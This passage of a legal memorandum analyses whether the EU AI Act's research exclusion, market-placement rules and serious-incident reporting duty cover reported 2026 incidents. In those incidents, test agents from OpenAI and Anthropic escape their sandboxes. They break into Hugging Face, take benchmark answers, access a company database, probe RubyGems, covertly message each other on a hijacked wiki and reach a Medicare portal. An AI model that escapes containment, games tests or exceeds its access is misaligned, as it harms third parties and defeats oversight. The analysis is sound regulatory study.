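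Anthropic's tests come closer to meeting the definition than OpenAI's, because its models had a live internet connection from the start. The Commission could therefore argue that Anthropic's tests took place outside a simulated environment, whatever the company intended. But it would still have to show that the models were working towards the "intended purpose" of a system, and that the tests served to check conformity with the Act.

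A court could read the exception more broadly than the definition suggests. Legislators presumably kept real-world testing within the Act because it can hurt people who are not part of the test, and an escaped agent can do the same. The broader reading would remove the obstacle in Article 2(8), but Article 55 would apply only if the model were also a general-purpose model under Article 3(63). The exception for research models in Article 3(63) contains nothing about real-world testing. The Act's detailed rules on such testing, in Article 60, concern high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models.

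Article 2(8) also requires companies to conduct excluded research "in accordance with applicable Union law". A company whose test exposes personal data can therefore face action under data protection law even if the AI Act does not apply. But the AI Office does not enforce data protection law, so this requirement gives it no basis to act under Article 55.

### Whether internal use counts as placing on the market

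Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its guidelines, the Commission lists the opposite cases as examples of placing a model on the market: internal use in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and internal use in processes that affect the rights of people in the EU.

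The Commission's reasoning is open to challenge. A recital that lists when duties do not apply does not establish that they apply in all other cases. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), a company places a model on the market only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not obviously supply it to anyone.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the fullest defence of applying the Act to models that stay inside a company. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He points out that "commercial activity" need not involve a sale, since the Act covers models that a company supplies free of charge. Another EU regulation explicitly counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo concedes, however, that this reading stretches the natural meaning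 of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that term and "putting into service".

According to the memorandum, a more persuasive argument is that a company could place a model on the market by giving its own staff an agent that runs on it. A model can do little useful work by itself, so a company that wants to use one internally has to connect it to tools, data and permissions, and the result is an AI system. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.

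The agents in the summer's tests were systems in this sense, but they may not have been put into service. The definition of putting into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union", and both developers are American. Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how strictly courts will read those words. They might cover a company whose European staff use the system, but would be harder to apply to a test run entirely in the United States. The definition also requires the company to use the system for its intended purpose, whereas an evaluation is meant to find out what the model can do. Pistillo accepts that research and testing before internal deployment probably fall outside the Act.

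The route would be more promising if a company had already used the model in its business before testing it. OpenAI said after the incident that it had ended its own researchers' access to the prototype, so they must have had access until then. They may only have been studying it, but if they were using it to write code for OpenAI's products, the Commission could argue that the model was already in service and that its work was essential to products OpenAI sells.

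OpenAI could then turn to Article 2(6), which excludes AI models and systems if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company built them and put them into service. Unlike the exclusion in Article 2(8), this one can continue after a model enters service. It is otherwise narrower, because research has to be the model's only purpose from the start, so a model that also helps staff with commercial work would not qualify.

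The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which gives special treatment to small-scale scientific research "under controlled conditions" and has separate rules for research aimed at products. By analogy, Article 2(6) might protect a small model trained by researchers to study deception, but not a powerful model used to help build the next commercial one. An evaluation from which agents escape does not look much like research under controlled conditions. A company could cite EU data protection law as a more favourable comparison, because it interprets scientific research broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. Neither comparison is decisive. OpenAI's statement that it never meant to release the prototype would help its case, although a model can serve commercial purposes without going on sale.

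The other kind of internal use in the guidelines is use that affects the rights of people in the EU, regardless of how important the model is to a product. If the database that Opus 4.7 reached included personal data about people in the EU, Anthropic's test affected their rights. But the example in the guidelines seems to be about processes that inherently concern people, such as screening job applicants. Extending it to a test that went wrong would make market placement depend on an accident, so a company could not know before running a test whether it would place the model on the market.

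### Duties that begin before release

Some of the Act's duties make little sense unless they begin during development. The clearest example is the duty to notify the Commission of a model that meets the 10^25 threshold. Article 52 requires notification within two weeks of the threshold being met or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". Because developers plan their computing needs in advance, the guidelines say they should estimate the total before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission then, before the model exists.

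Article 55(1)(b) also helps the Commission because the systemic risks it covers can arise from a model's "development" as well as from its release or later use. If the duty concerned only what happens after release, the word "development" would add little. The recitals call for measures throughout a model's life cycle, and the guidelines conclude that providers must assess and mitigate risk continuously during that time. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu takes this to mean that the duties apply from the start of pre-training.

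Scannell and Küsters could reply that a risk can stem from development and still appear only after release, for instance if a company trains a model on dangerous material and customers later misuse what it learned. The word "development" would then have a purpose even if the duty began at release. They could also point out that Article 55(1)(b) refers to the development of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and that a model excluded by Article 3(63) cannot belong to that class.

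These provisions can be reconciled in two ways. On the broader reading, a company must comply during development if it intends to release the model. The notification rule supports this, because a duty to notify before training would be pointless if it had no force until release. On the narrower reading, the duties take effect at release but also cover the company's earlier conduct. A company that releases a model would then have to be able to show that it assessed the risks of developing it, including any that testing revealed.

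The Code tends to support the stronger reading. According to Pistillo, its safety and security chapter calls for measures before a model goes on the market, and signatories commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic's signatures cannot extend the Act to models it does not cover, but they would make it awkward for the companies to claim that nobody expected them to manage risks during development. The memorandum separates these early duties, which concern models the Act covers, from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company permanently. Even under the stronger reading, the Act does not cover a model that its developer never intends to release.

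The Commission could also base its case on the models a company already sells, without classifying the internal one. OpenAI and Anthropic have Article 55 duties for every systemic-risk model they have on the EU market, and a prototype's escape may be evidence about those models too. The Commission could find that OpenAI had failed to assess the risks of Sol properly and cite the prototype's behaviour as part of the evidence.

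The Commission may have something like this in mind. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. Those two claims are consistent if the failure concerns a model that was on the market or that the company was preparing to release. They are much harder to reconcile for a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, because the exempt research would then itself be the breach.

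To use the argument from commercial models, the Commission would need a concrete link between those models and the one being tested, such as a shared test environment, a shared security team or a common pre-training run. It could not simply argue that a company which makes one covered model must follow Article 55 in everything it does. On that reading, a company's first release would end the Article 2(8) exclusion for all its later research, and nothing in the text suggests that the legislators wanted that.

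### Three cases

The table shows how the readings' results differ for a research model that its developer never releases, a model that goes on sale a few weeks after the incident, and a model already on sale that its developer tests with lowered safeguards. The last column uses the test that a Commission official described to Euronews, under which the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market.

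| Case | If the duties start at release | If they follow the life cycle | If an escape with effects in the EU is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model, never released | Not covered | Covered only through a link to a model on sale or through certain internal uses | Covered |
| Model released weeks after the incident | Not covered during the test; duties begin at release | Covered from the start of pre-training | Covered |
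| Released model with safeguards lowered | Covered | Covered | Covered, even without an escape |

OpenAI's prototype and Anthropic's internal test model are research models that will never reach the market. A company that never places a model on the market does not become its provider under Article 2(1)(a). The Commission would therefore gain nothing by arguing that Article 2(8) cannot protect these models because it excludes only activity "prior to" market placement. On that premise, the Act would not apply to them anyway. The Commission would do better to look for a shared pre-training run or ordinary internal use. If it finds neither, it can at most treat the model's behaviour as evidence about other models.

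Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 would fit the case of a later release if Anthropic tested it shortly before offering it in the EU, but it is not clear that any of the summer's models does. A company could object that its duties would then depend on a decision it had not yet made, since the same test would be lawful if it cancelled the release but might be a breach if it went ahead. EU law requires that a company be able to tell in advance which conduct can lead to a fine.

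The objection has some force, but less for models this large. A developer spends a great deal of money training a frontier model and usually knows whether it means to sell it. It may also have notified the Commission of the model months earlier. The Commission could also avoid the problem by examining only what the company did at release, when the company had to take account of everything it had learned from its tests. A provider that put a model on sale without considering a recent break-in by that model could hardly rely on the research exclusion.

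**The released model.** This covers Sol, assuming it was available in the EU at the time of the attack, and possibly Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. OpenAI could argue that it never placed the tested version on the market, because customers only received the version with full safeguards. But Article 55 applies to the model, and the guidelines count different stages of a model's development as one model. The Code also provides for versions of a model with different safeguards. As Pistillo notes, signatories have to describe the versions they sell or use, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations".

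A subtler version of the argument is that the agent software that let Sol act on its own during the test was arguably an unreleased AI system, and Article 2(8) excludes testing of systems as well as models. A court should be reluctant to accept this, because a provider could then avoid its duties at any time by running a commercial model in new software. The test was still an activity regarding a model already on the market.

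If the Act covers models that are still being tested, the research exclusion would not prevent the Commission from asking whether OpenAI adequately contained the test in which it lowered the safeguards. This would not mean that OpenAI was wrong to lower them, since the Act requires adversarial testing.

### The Commission's position and its critics

Commission officials have presented the existing law as sufficient. When they confirmed on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies, they also promoted the Act's requirements for strict monitoring, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. According to Bot Mutiny, the official who later spoke to Euronews on condition of anonymity said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market, "as was the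 case for Hugging Face". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Euronews reported that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident also affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but it does not identify a provision that allows the regulator to. The Act ties model providers' duties to placing a model on the market, and nobody supplies a product when an agent breaks into a server. The phrase about an impact on the EU market resembles the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). That definition helps determine which general-purpose models are dangerous enough for Article 55, but it does not extend the Act to models that Article 3(63) excludes.

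Article 2(1)(c) also does not extend the Act to models that are still being tested, although it comes closest of the Act's provisions to making coverage depend on effects in the EU. It applies the Act to foreign providers of AI systems if someone uses the system's output in the EU. An intrusion is not obviously an "output" that anyone uses, and the paragraph concerns AI systems, whereas Article 55 imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models.

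The official's position is easier to defend as a statement about enforcement priorities. On the life-cycle reading, the duties already apply to many models during testing, and the Commission may choose, as it is free to do, to enforce them only when a test harms someone outside the company. But this explanation works only for models the Act already covers. It would not extend to a pure research prototype, however much damage the prototype did.

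When the Act began to apply also affects which conduct the Commission could call a breach. If it applied only from the moment of escape, a company could not have breached it by building a weak test environment beforehand, and the Commission could examine only how the company reacted afterwards. Bloomberg's sources described a failure of risk assessment during the research itself, which could be a breach only if the duties already applied before the escape. If the Commission opens a formal case, it will have to choose between these theories or use different ones for different models.

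Companies can cite the Commission's own publications against it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, and under EU case law it cannot depart from such published rules in an individual case without good reason. This is of limited help to a company with an unreleased model, because the guidelines include the life-cycle reading and the examples of internal use. The statement in *Scope and objectives* that research before release is not subject to the Act is more favourable, but a one-sentence summary for the general public is unlikely to outweigh the detailed guidelines.

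Scannell and Küsters agree that the Act does not cover the testing phase. Tech Policy Press describes the Hugging Face attack as a real-world example of the kind of systemic risk that the Act was designed to address. Both views can be right, because the legislators clearly worried about loss of control and cyberattacks but seem to have assumed that such harm would come from models on the market. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but think that future incidents may not be. This fits a reading in which coverage depends on which models are involved in the incident.

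Article 55 requires providers to report harmful events called serious incidents, and Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report those that arise from tests before release. He suggests using the Code, new guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations. New guidance could settle how the Commission treats models that a company intends to release. It could not safely extend the reporting duty to pure research models, because guidance cannot override Articles 2(8) and 3(63). Covering those models would probably require an amendment to the Act.

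## The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) contains the reporting duty that Küsters wants the Commission to clarify. In Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. The provider must report this to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

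This duty is probably the easiest of the four in Article 55 for the Commission to check by letter. The Commission knows which reports it has received, and its spokesperson says it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were. If a company counts more incidents than it reported, the Commission can ask why. The company would most likely answer that the unreported incidents were not serious in the legal sense.

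### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), in the European Commission's published text, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four results:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) an infringement of duties under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
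- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

All four items on the list are consequences, and they include neither loss of control nor unauthorised access to a computer. An agent could therefore escape from its test environment and spend a week on someone else's servers without causing a serious incident, provided it did no serious damage and nobody infringed the rules in point (c).

It is also unclear how bad the damage has to be. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act defines many of the terms vaguely or not at all, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. Points (a) and (d) set no numerical threshold for "serious". Point (c) does not use the word, so on a literal reading one breach of data protection law by one chatbot would be enough.

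### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 contains another reporting duty, which is easy to confuse with this one because both use the same definition of a serious incident. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to report to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. It will have little practical effect before December 2027 because the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a hacking test, which is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

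In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 that expressly excludes Article 55(1)(c). The Commission has issued a reporting template for model providers, but apparently no comparable explanation of which incidents count as serious.

The draft is still the best evidence of how the Commission reads the shared definition. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, an infringement of fundamental rights is reportable only if the interference is significant and large-scale. The draft's examples include recruitment software that discriminates and credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. By that standard, a leak of a few hundred records would probably not qualify. The Commission might set a lower threshold under Article 55, where reports are meant to warn it about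 the most dangerous models, but it has not said it will.

### Systems and models

Article 3(49) refers to incidents of an AI *system*, the finished software built around a model, while Article 55 places the reporting duty on the provider of the *model*.

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model and the chatbot's advice seriously harms a customer. On a strict reading of the reporting duty, OpenAI could say that it had nothing to report because the malfunctioning system was the bank's.

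That reading would leave the duty with little use, since the public encounters these models almost entirely through systems. It also contradicts Recital 115, under which a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The words "directly or indirectly" in the definition allow for a chain of causes from the model through someone else's product. The better view is that the chain must include a system, but not necessarily the model provider's own.

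The gap matters little for the summer's incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own models as agents and so supplied both the model and all or most of the system. It would matter more if someone stole a model, because a thief can copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without interfering with any working AI system.

Recital 115 mentions development as well as use, which suggests that legislators expected some reports to concern incidents that happen before a model's release. But a recital cannot make the Act apply to a model that the research exclusion covers.

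### Deadlines and the template

The Act does not say how many days "without undue delay" allows, but Measure 9.3 of the Code, part of Commitment 9 on serious incidents, sets specific deadlines. The deadlines below for the first report come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. The last column shows which point of Article 3(49) each category matches.

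| Kind of incident | Deadline in the Code | Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | (b) |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | none |
| Death of a person | 10 days | (a) |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | (a), (c), (d) |

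Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion is enough, so the provider cannot wait for proof that the model caused the harm.

The Commission published its template on 4 November 2025 as a means of showing compliance with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It follows the nine items in the Code. Seven of them belong in the first report:

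- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the provider has done or intends to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The provider can leave gaps in the first report if it says so. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the provider's monitoring of its models, such as data on near misses. The root cause analysis has to cover the model's inputs, its outputs and any safeguards that failed. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

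The act legal summary notes that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The omission is minor but awkward, because the procedure has several stages.

### Whether the Code goes further than the Act

The Code adds a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention. The Code's other deadlines closely follow Article 73, which allows two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents.

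The five-day deadline could apply only to incidents that already qualify. A provider would then have five days instead of fifteen to report a cyberattack that causes an infringement of data protection law, but would not have to report one that caused none of the four harms. This reading keeps the Code within the limits of the Act. However, it fits badly with the example of stolen weights, because such a theft mainly hurts the company that owns the model. Copying the weights is hard to describe as harm to property, even if the weights themselves could be called property.

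On the more natural reading, signatories promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if none of the four harms follows, so the Code goes further than the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both made this promise, but signing the Code cannot widen the Act's definition of a serious incident. If a signatory did not report a breach that falls outside that definition, in Article 3(49), the Commission could ask more questions but could not fine it under Article 55(1)(c).

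### Hugging Face

Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a "limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials used by its services, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe the harm as financially limited and without physical injury, which rules out point (a). Point (b) also seems not to apply, because nothing suggests an irreversible disruption, even if a platform for AI models counts as critical infrastructure.

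This leaves property and fundamental rights. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and replace the stolen credentials, which may have cost a considerable amount. It is unclear whether this was serious harm to property, because the figures are not public and a court might not treat data and lost working time as property.

Point (c) is more promising if the datasets or accounts contained personal data about people in the EU, since data protection is a fundamental right. But a hack does not prove an infringement, because the Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21), that unauthorised access alone does not show that the victim's security was inadequate. The Commission might instead argue that OpenAI infringed the law because its agents took personal data without a legal basis. OpenAI would reply that it never decided to collect the data.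 Nobody can settle the point without knowing what was in the datasets.

Causation is the easiest part of the case to establish, but only because OpenAI cooperated. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five days but could not tell which model was attacking it. OpenAI identified the model through its own investigation.

The incident was clearly reportable under the Code as a serious cyberattack. There are reasonable arguments both for and against its being reportable under the Act alone. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which is mainly about a different incident, confirms that OpenAI reported this one to the AI Office.

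OpenAI also seems to have reported on time. It has said that it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI made its public statement five days later, on 21 July. Commission officials say OpenAI had informed them before then. The five days would have started earlier if OpenAI's security team had traced the unusual activity to the company's own models before 16 July. This conclusion also assumes that what OpenAI told the officials contained enough to count as an initial report.

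Bastians and Herbosch argue in Lawfare that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In the words of their title, the Act mandates reporting only "if we're lucky". Luck may have strengthened the case for a duty to report this incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably on sale, so OpenAI could not easily claim that the whole incident fell under the research exclusion, and the agents took something from an identifiable victim. If the prototype had acted alone, or had looked around without taking anything, the case for a legal duty to report would have been much weaker, although the containment failure would have been just as bad.

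Some American laws set a higher threshold for reporting. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three states define identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

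The Act sets a lower threshold for harm, since serious injury to one person is enough. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism still applies, because a company has to establish the harm before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are supposed to help the authorities find out what happened.

### Anthropic's three organisations

Anthropic has published more about its incidents than OpenAI had at a comparable stage, but it is unclear whether it filed a formal report. The Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* said only that both providers had informed the Commission "bilaterally", which could mean a completed template or a phone call. No public statement by Anthropic or the Commission appears to settle the question.

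The most serious known harm is that Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Point (c) might apply if the rows held names and addresses of people in the EU, with the same doubts as in the Hugging Face case, but it would not apply if they held stock levels or test results from a company in Texas. Anthropic has not named the organisations, which may be why the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU. For the other two organisations, the public record shows unauthorised access but no serious damage.

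Anthropic's models gained the access themselves. People had mistakenly left the internet connection open, but this does not break the causal chain, because the definition also covers indirect causes.

On the known facts, the legal duty to report is doubtful for one of the organisations and unlikely for the other two. The Code's cybersecurity category is a closer fit, but it requires a serious breach, and Anthropic could argue that entering a system without doing much there does not qualify. If the category did apply, the first report was due by 29 July, five days after Anthropic had identified all three incidents and one day before it published its account.

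The Commission might have a better case over the duty to keep track of incidents. Anthropic found intrusions from April only when it searched its records in July. A reporting deadline that runs from awareness gives providers no incentive to look. Article 55(1)(c) reduces this problem because it requires providers to keep track of incidents as well as report them, and a provider that never checked its test logs would find it hard to show that it was keeping track. But the duty covers only information about serious incidents, so if none of the three incidents was serious, Anthropic had no legal duty to track them.

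### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software packages. In September 2026, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal incident report.

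OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it had been unable to confirm the claim about exploiting vulnerabilities.

Even if the researchers are right, the known facts show an attempt but no harm. An attempt does not satisfy Article 3(49), however much harm it nearly caused, and is hard to call a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code if the agents never got in. OpenAI therefore seems to have had no duty to report. That conclusion would change if the agents had altered a package, because many companies could then have installed the altered version without noticing.

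Euractiv infers from OpenAI's silence that the company may interpret its duty fairly narrowly, since the only incident it was known to have reported was also the most serious. The inference is reasonable, but a company that faithfully applied the definition of a serious incident would have made the same choices.

Press reports also conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident from the spring, in which its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and a PYMNTS article, both citing Reuters, state that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report. Euractiv, however, wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

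Both versions may go back to the same remarks. TNW quotes Regnier as saying that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", and Euractiv's denial links to one of its own articles with that phrase in the web address. Perhaps Regnier was speaking about the report on Hugging Face and some journalists thought he meant the wiki, or the other way round. Reuters is usually careful, but Euractiv wrote later, after speaking to the Commission again, so it remains unclear which version is right.

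The answer matters for the main argument that OpenAI has reported too much. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) discusses the wiki and accepts that OpenAI filed a report. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, compares the incident with each part of the definition. He argues that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account points to an infringement of fundamental rights, and a disused wiki full of agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property. He had placed the wiki below the Act's threshold the day before, in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026).

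His reading of the law is convincing whichever account of the filing is correct. It doesn't contradict Bastians and Herbosch, because they are discussing the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents did take something. If anything, the wiki is the kind of later incident they fear the Act will miss.

Hennis also shows that the Code covers less serious events, including near misses, a term that does not appear in the Act. After a near miss, a signatory may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. It should also consider near misses when identifying systemic risks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. RubyGems fits that definition well if the researchers' account is accurate.

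The Code does not require a separate report to the AI Office for each near miss, but it suggests ways to find them, including monitoring software repositories and public forums. OpenAI's agents used a software repository in one episode and a public forum in the other, and outsiders discovered both episodes. The Commission can use an information request to ask whether OpenAI was monitoring repositories and forums at the time and what it found.

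The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no public information about a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. Euractiv reports that in mid-September 2026 the company disclosed further cases of models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework to speed up its reporting.

### The Medicare portal

Bot Mutiny's tracker of OpenAI's rogue agents also lists access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which raises the question of whether harm outside the EU counts. Article 3(49) does not say that a death, an injury or damage to property has to occur in the EU. If an AI system killed someone in Sydney and was based on a model also marketed in Europe, that model would be just as dangerous in Berlin, and the AI Office would have good reason to want to know about the death. Article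 55(1)(b) limits the duty to assess and mitigate risks to those "at Union level", but the reporting duty in point (c) has no such limit, and a court could take the difference to be deliberate.

A company could object that all of Article 55 concerns systemic risk, which the Act defines by its impact on the EU market, and that legislators are unlikely to have wanted reports to Brussels about every accident in the world. This objection is weaker because the definition of a serious incident covers only grave accidents, so the number of foreign reports should be manageable.

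Point (c), by contrast, refers to duties under EU law. An agent that opens an Australian patient's file may well breach Australian privacy law, but EU data protection law would not normally apply if an American company ran the agent in the United States and the file had no connection with Europe.

Point (c) probably does not apply to the Medicare portal incident because of where any harm occurred. Whether the other points apply depends on what the agent did once it had access. A health insurance portal might count as critical infrastructure, but access alone is not a serious and irreversible disruption. Access also does not seriously harm anyone's health or property, unless the agent exposed medical information that someone later misused. Bot Mutiny attributes the access to OpenAI's agents, and if that is right, causation is not in doubt.

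The Code might still require a report, since unauthorised access to a government health portal looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code does not limit such breaches to Europe. There appears to be no public record of a report to the AI Office. If OpenAI did not send one, the Commission could ask why the Code's five-day deadline did not apply and when OpenAI first knew of the breach.

### Whether a report concedes that the Act applies

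A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident may worry that reporting will count against it. The Code partly addresses this worry, as its signatories recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing" (quoted by Hennis). The act legal summary compares this to data protection law, under which notifying the authorities of a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

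Companies may be reluctant to report incidents. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the threat of fines discourages people from coming forward. Under Article 55, the body that receives the reports can also fine the company, including for failing to report.

The passage in the Code concerns only wrongdoing and does not address whether a company that files a report accepts that the Act covers the model. In principle, filing a report does not imply acceptance, because coverage depends on the law and the facts about the model, not on whether the company has filed a report. The company may have reported out of caution, or because it promised to when it signed the Code. A careful company would state in the report that filing it does not concede coverage, just as it can reserve its position when it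 answers an information request.

The legal basis of OpenAI's reporting is partly unclear, which helps the company. According to TNW, nobody has specified which obligation, if any, the report on the wiki was meant to fulfil. If a company files without citing Article 55(1)(c), the Commission can hardly treat the filing as acceptance of that provision.

The report template requires the company to name the model, describe the chain of events and, in the final report, explain which safeguards failed. The Code does not prevent the Commission from using these facts to decide what to ask next, or as evidence that the company breached a different duty. A report could also make it harder for the company to claim later that it had never considered whether the Act might apply.

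If OpenAI completed the template for the Hugging Face attack, the Commission already has OpenAI's account of what GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype each did. OpenAI can still argue that the prototype was never subject to the Act.

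## The duties to assess risk, reduce it and secure the model

The facts in an incident report can also be evidence of whether a provider met the other three duties in Article 55(1). Point (a) requires a provider to evaluate its model, point (b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and point (d) to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A provider can breach any of these duties without anyone suffering serious harm, so the Commission could act against a provider over a failed test environment even if the escape did not meet the legal definition of a serious incident. Like the reporting duty, these duties apply only if the Act covers the model.

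### Evaluating the model

Point (a) requires evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 114* explains that these evaluations are necessary particularly before a model first goes on the market. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, from July 2026, likewise called testing before release key to reducing risk.

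The Code supports OpenAI's decision to lower the safeguards for its hacking test, because it calls for evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities. If the model refuses to attack anything during the test, evaluators learn little about how well it could attack.

Point (a) is about what the provider learns, and its wording does not address the safety of third parties. A company could learn exactly what its model can do from a test that damages someone else's servers. The damage would raise a question under point (b), but the evaluation itself might still be sound.

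The summer's incidents raise some doubts about the quality of the tests. OpenAI's models took the solutions from Hugging Face, so their test scores did not show whether they could solve the problems themselves. That would be a problem under point (a) if OpenAI had relied on those scores when assessing a model for release, though nothing public suggests that it did. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did, and a company cannot be sure what a test is measuring if it does not know what the test environment is connected to.

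What the state of the art requires is also debatable. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) describes a dispute among security specialists over whether to connect sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers study dangerous software, to the internet. Some argue that measuring a model's abilities requires realistic conditions, which may include controlled internet access. But specialists have isolated sandboxes for a generation to prevent collateral damage. A provider could cite this dispute to defend a connection it had deliberately opened and limited. The dispute would be of little help to Anthropic, which did not know the connection was open and so could not have limited it.

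The Act does not clearly require a provider to let outsiders test its models. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a provider that did all its own testing could still comply with point (a). The Code is stricter and normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

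The Code is less clear about how much access those evaluators should have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. A company that tells the Commission how much access it gives may therefore not know whether that access is appropriate. The paper also finds that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The AI Office has been working on related questions through two European Commission documents, a workshop report titled *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* and a *Call for participants* that sought expert input on "embedded evaluations".

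Anthropic could not call Irregular an external evaluator just for supplying the test environment, because an external evaluator has to reach its own conclusions about the model.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September that the company may have limited an independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had given information to the research organisations METR and Redwood for the audit. The letter relies partly on press reports. Even if it is right, limiting the audit would not in itself breach point (a), which concerns evaluations before release rather than investigations after an incident. It would still be relevant to the Commission's question about what developers do with outside safety advice.

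### Assessing and mitigating systemic risks

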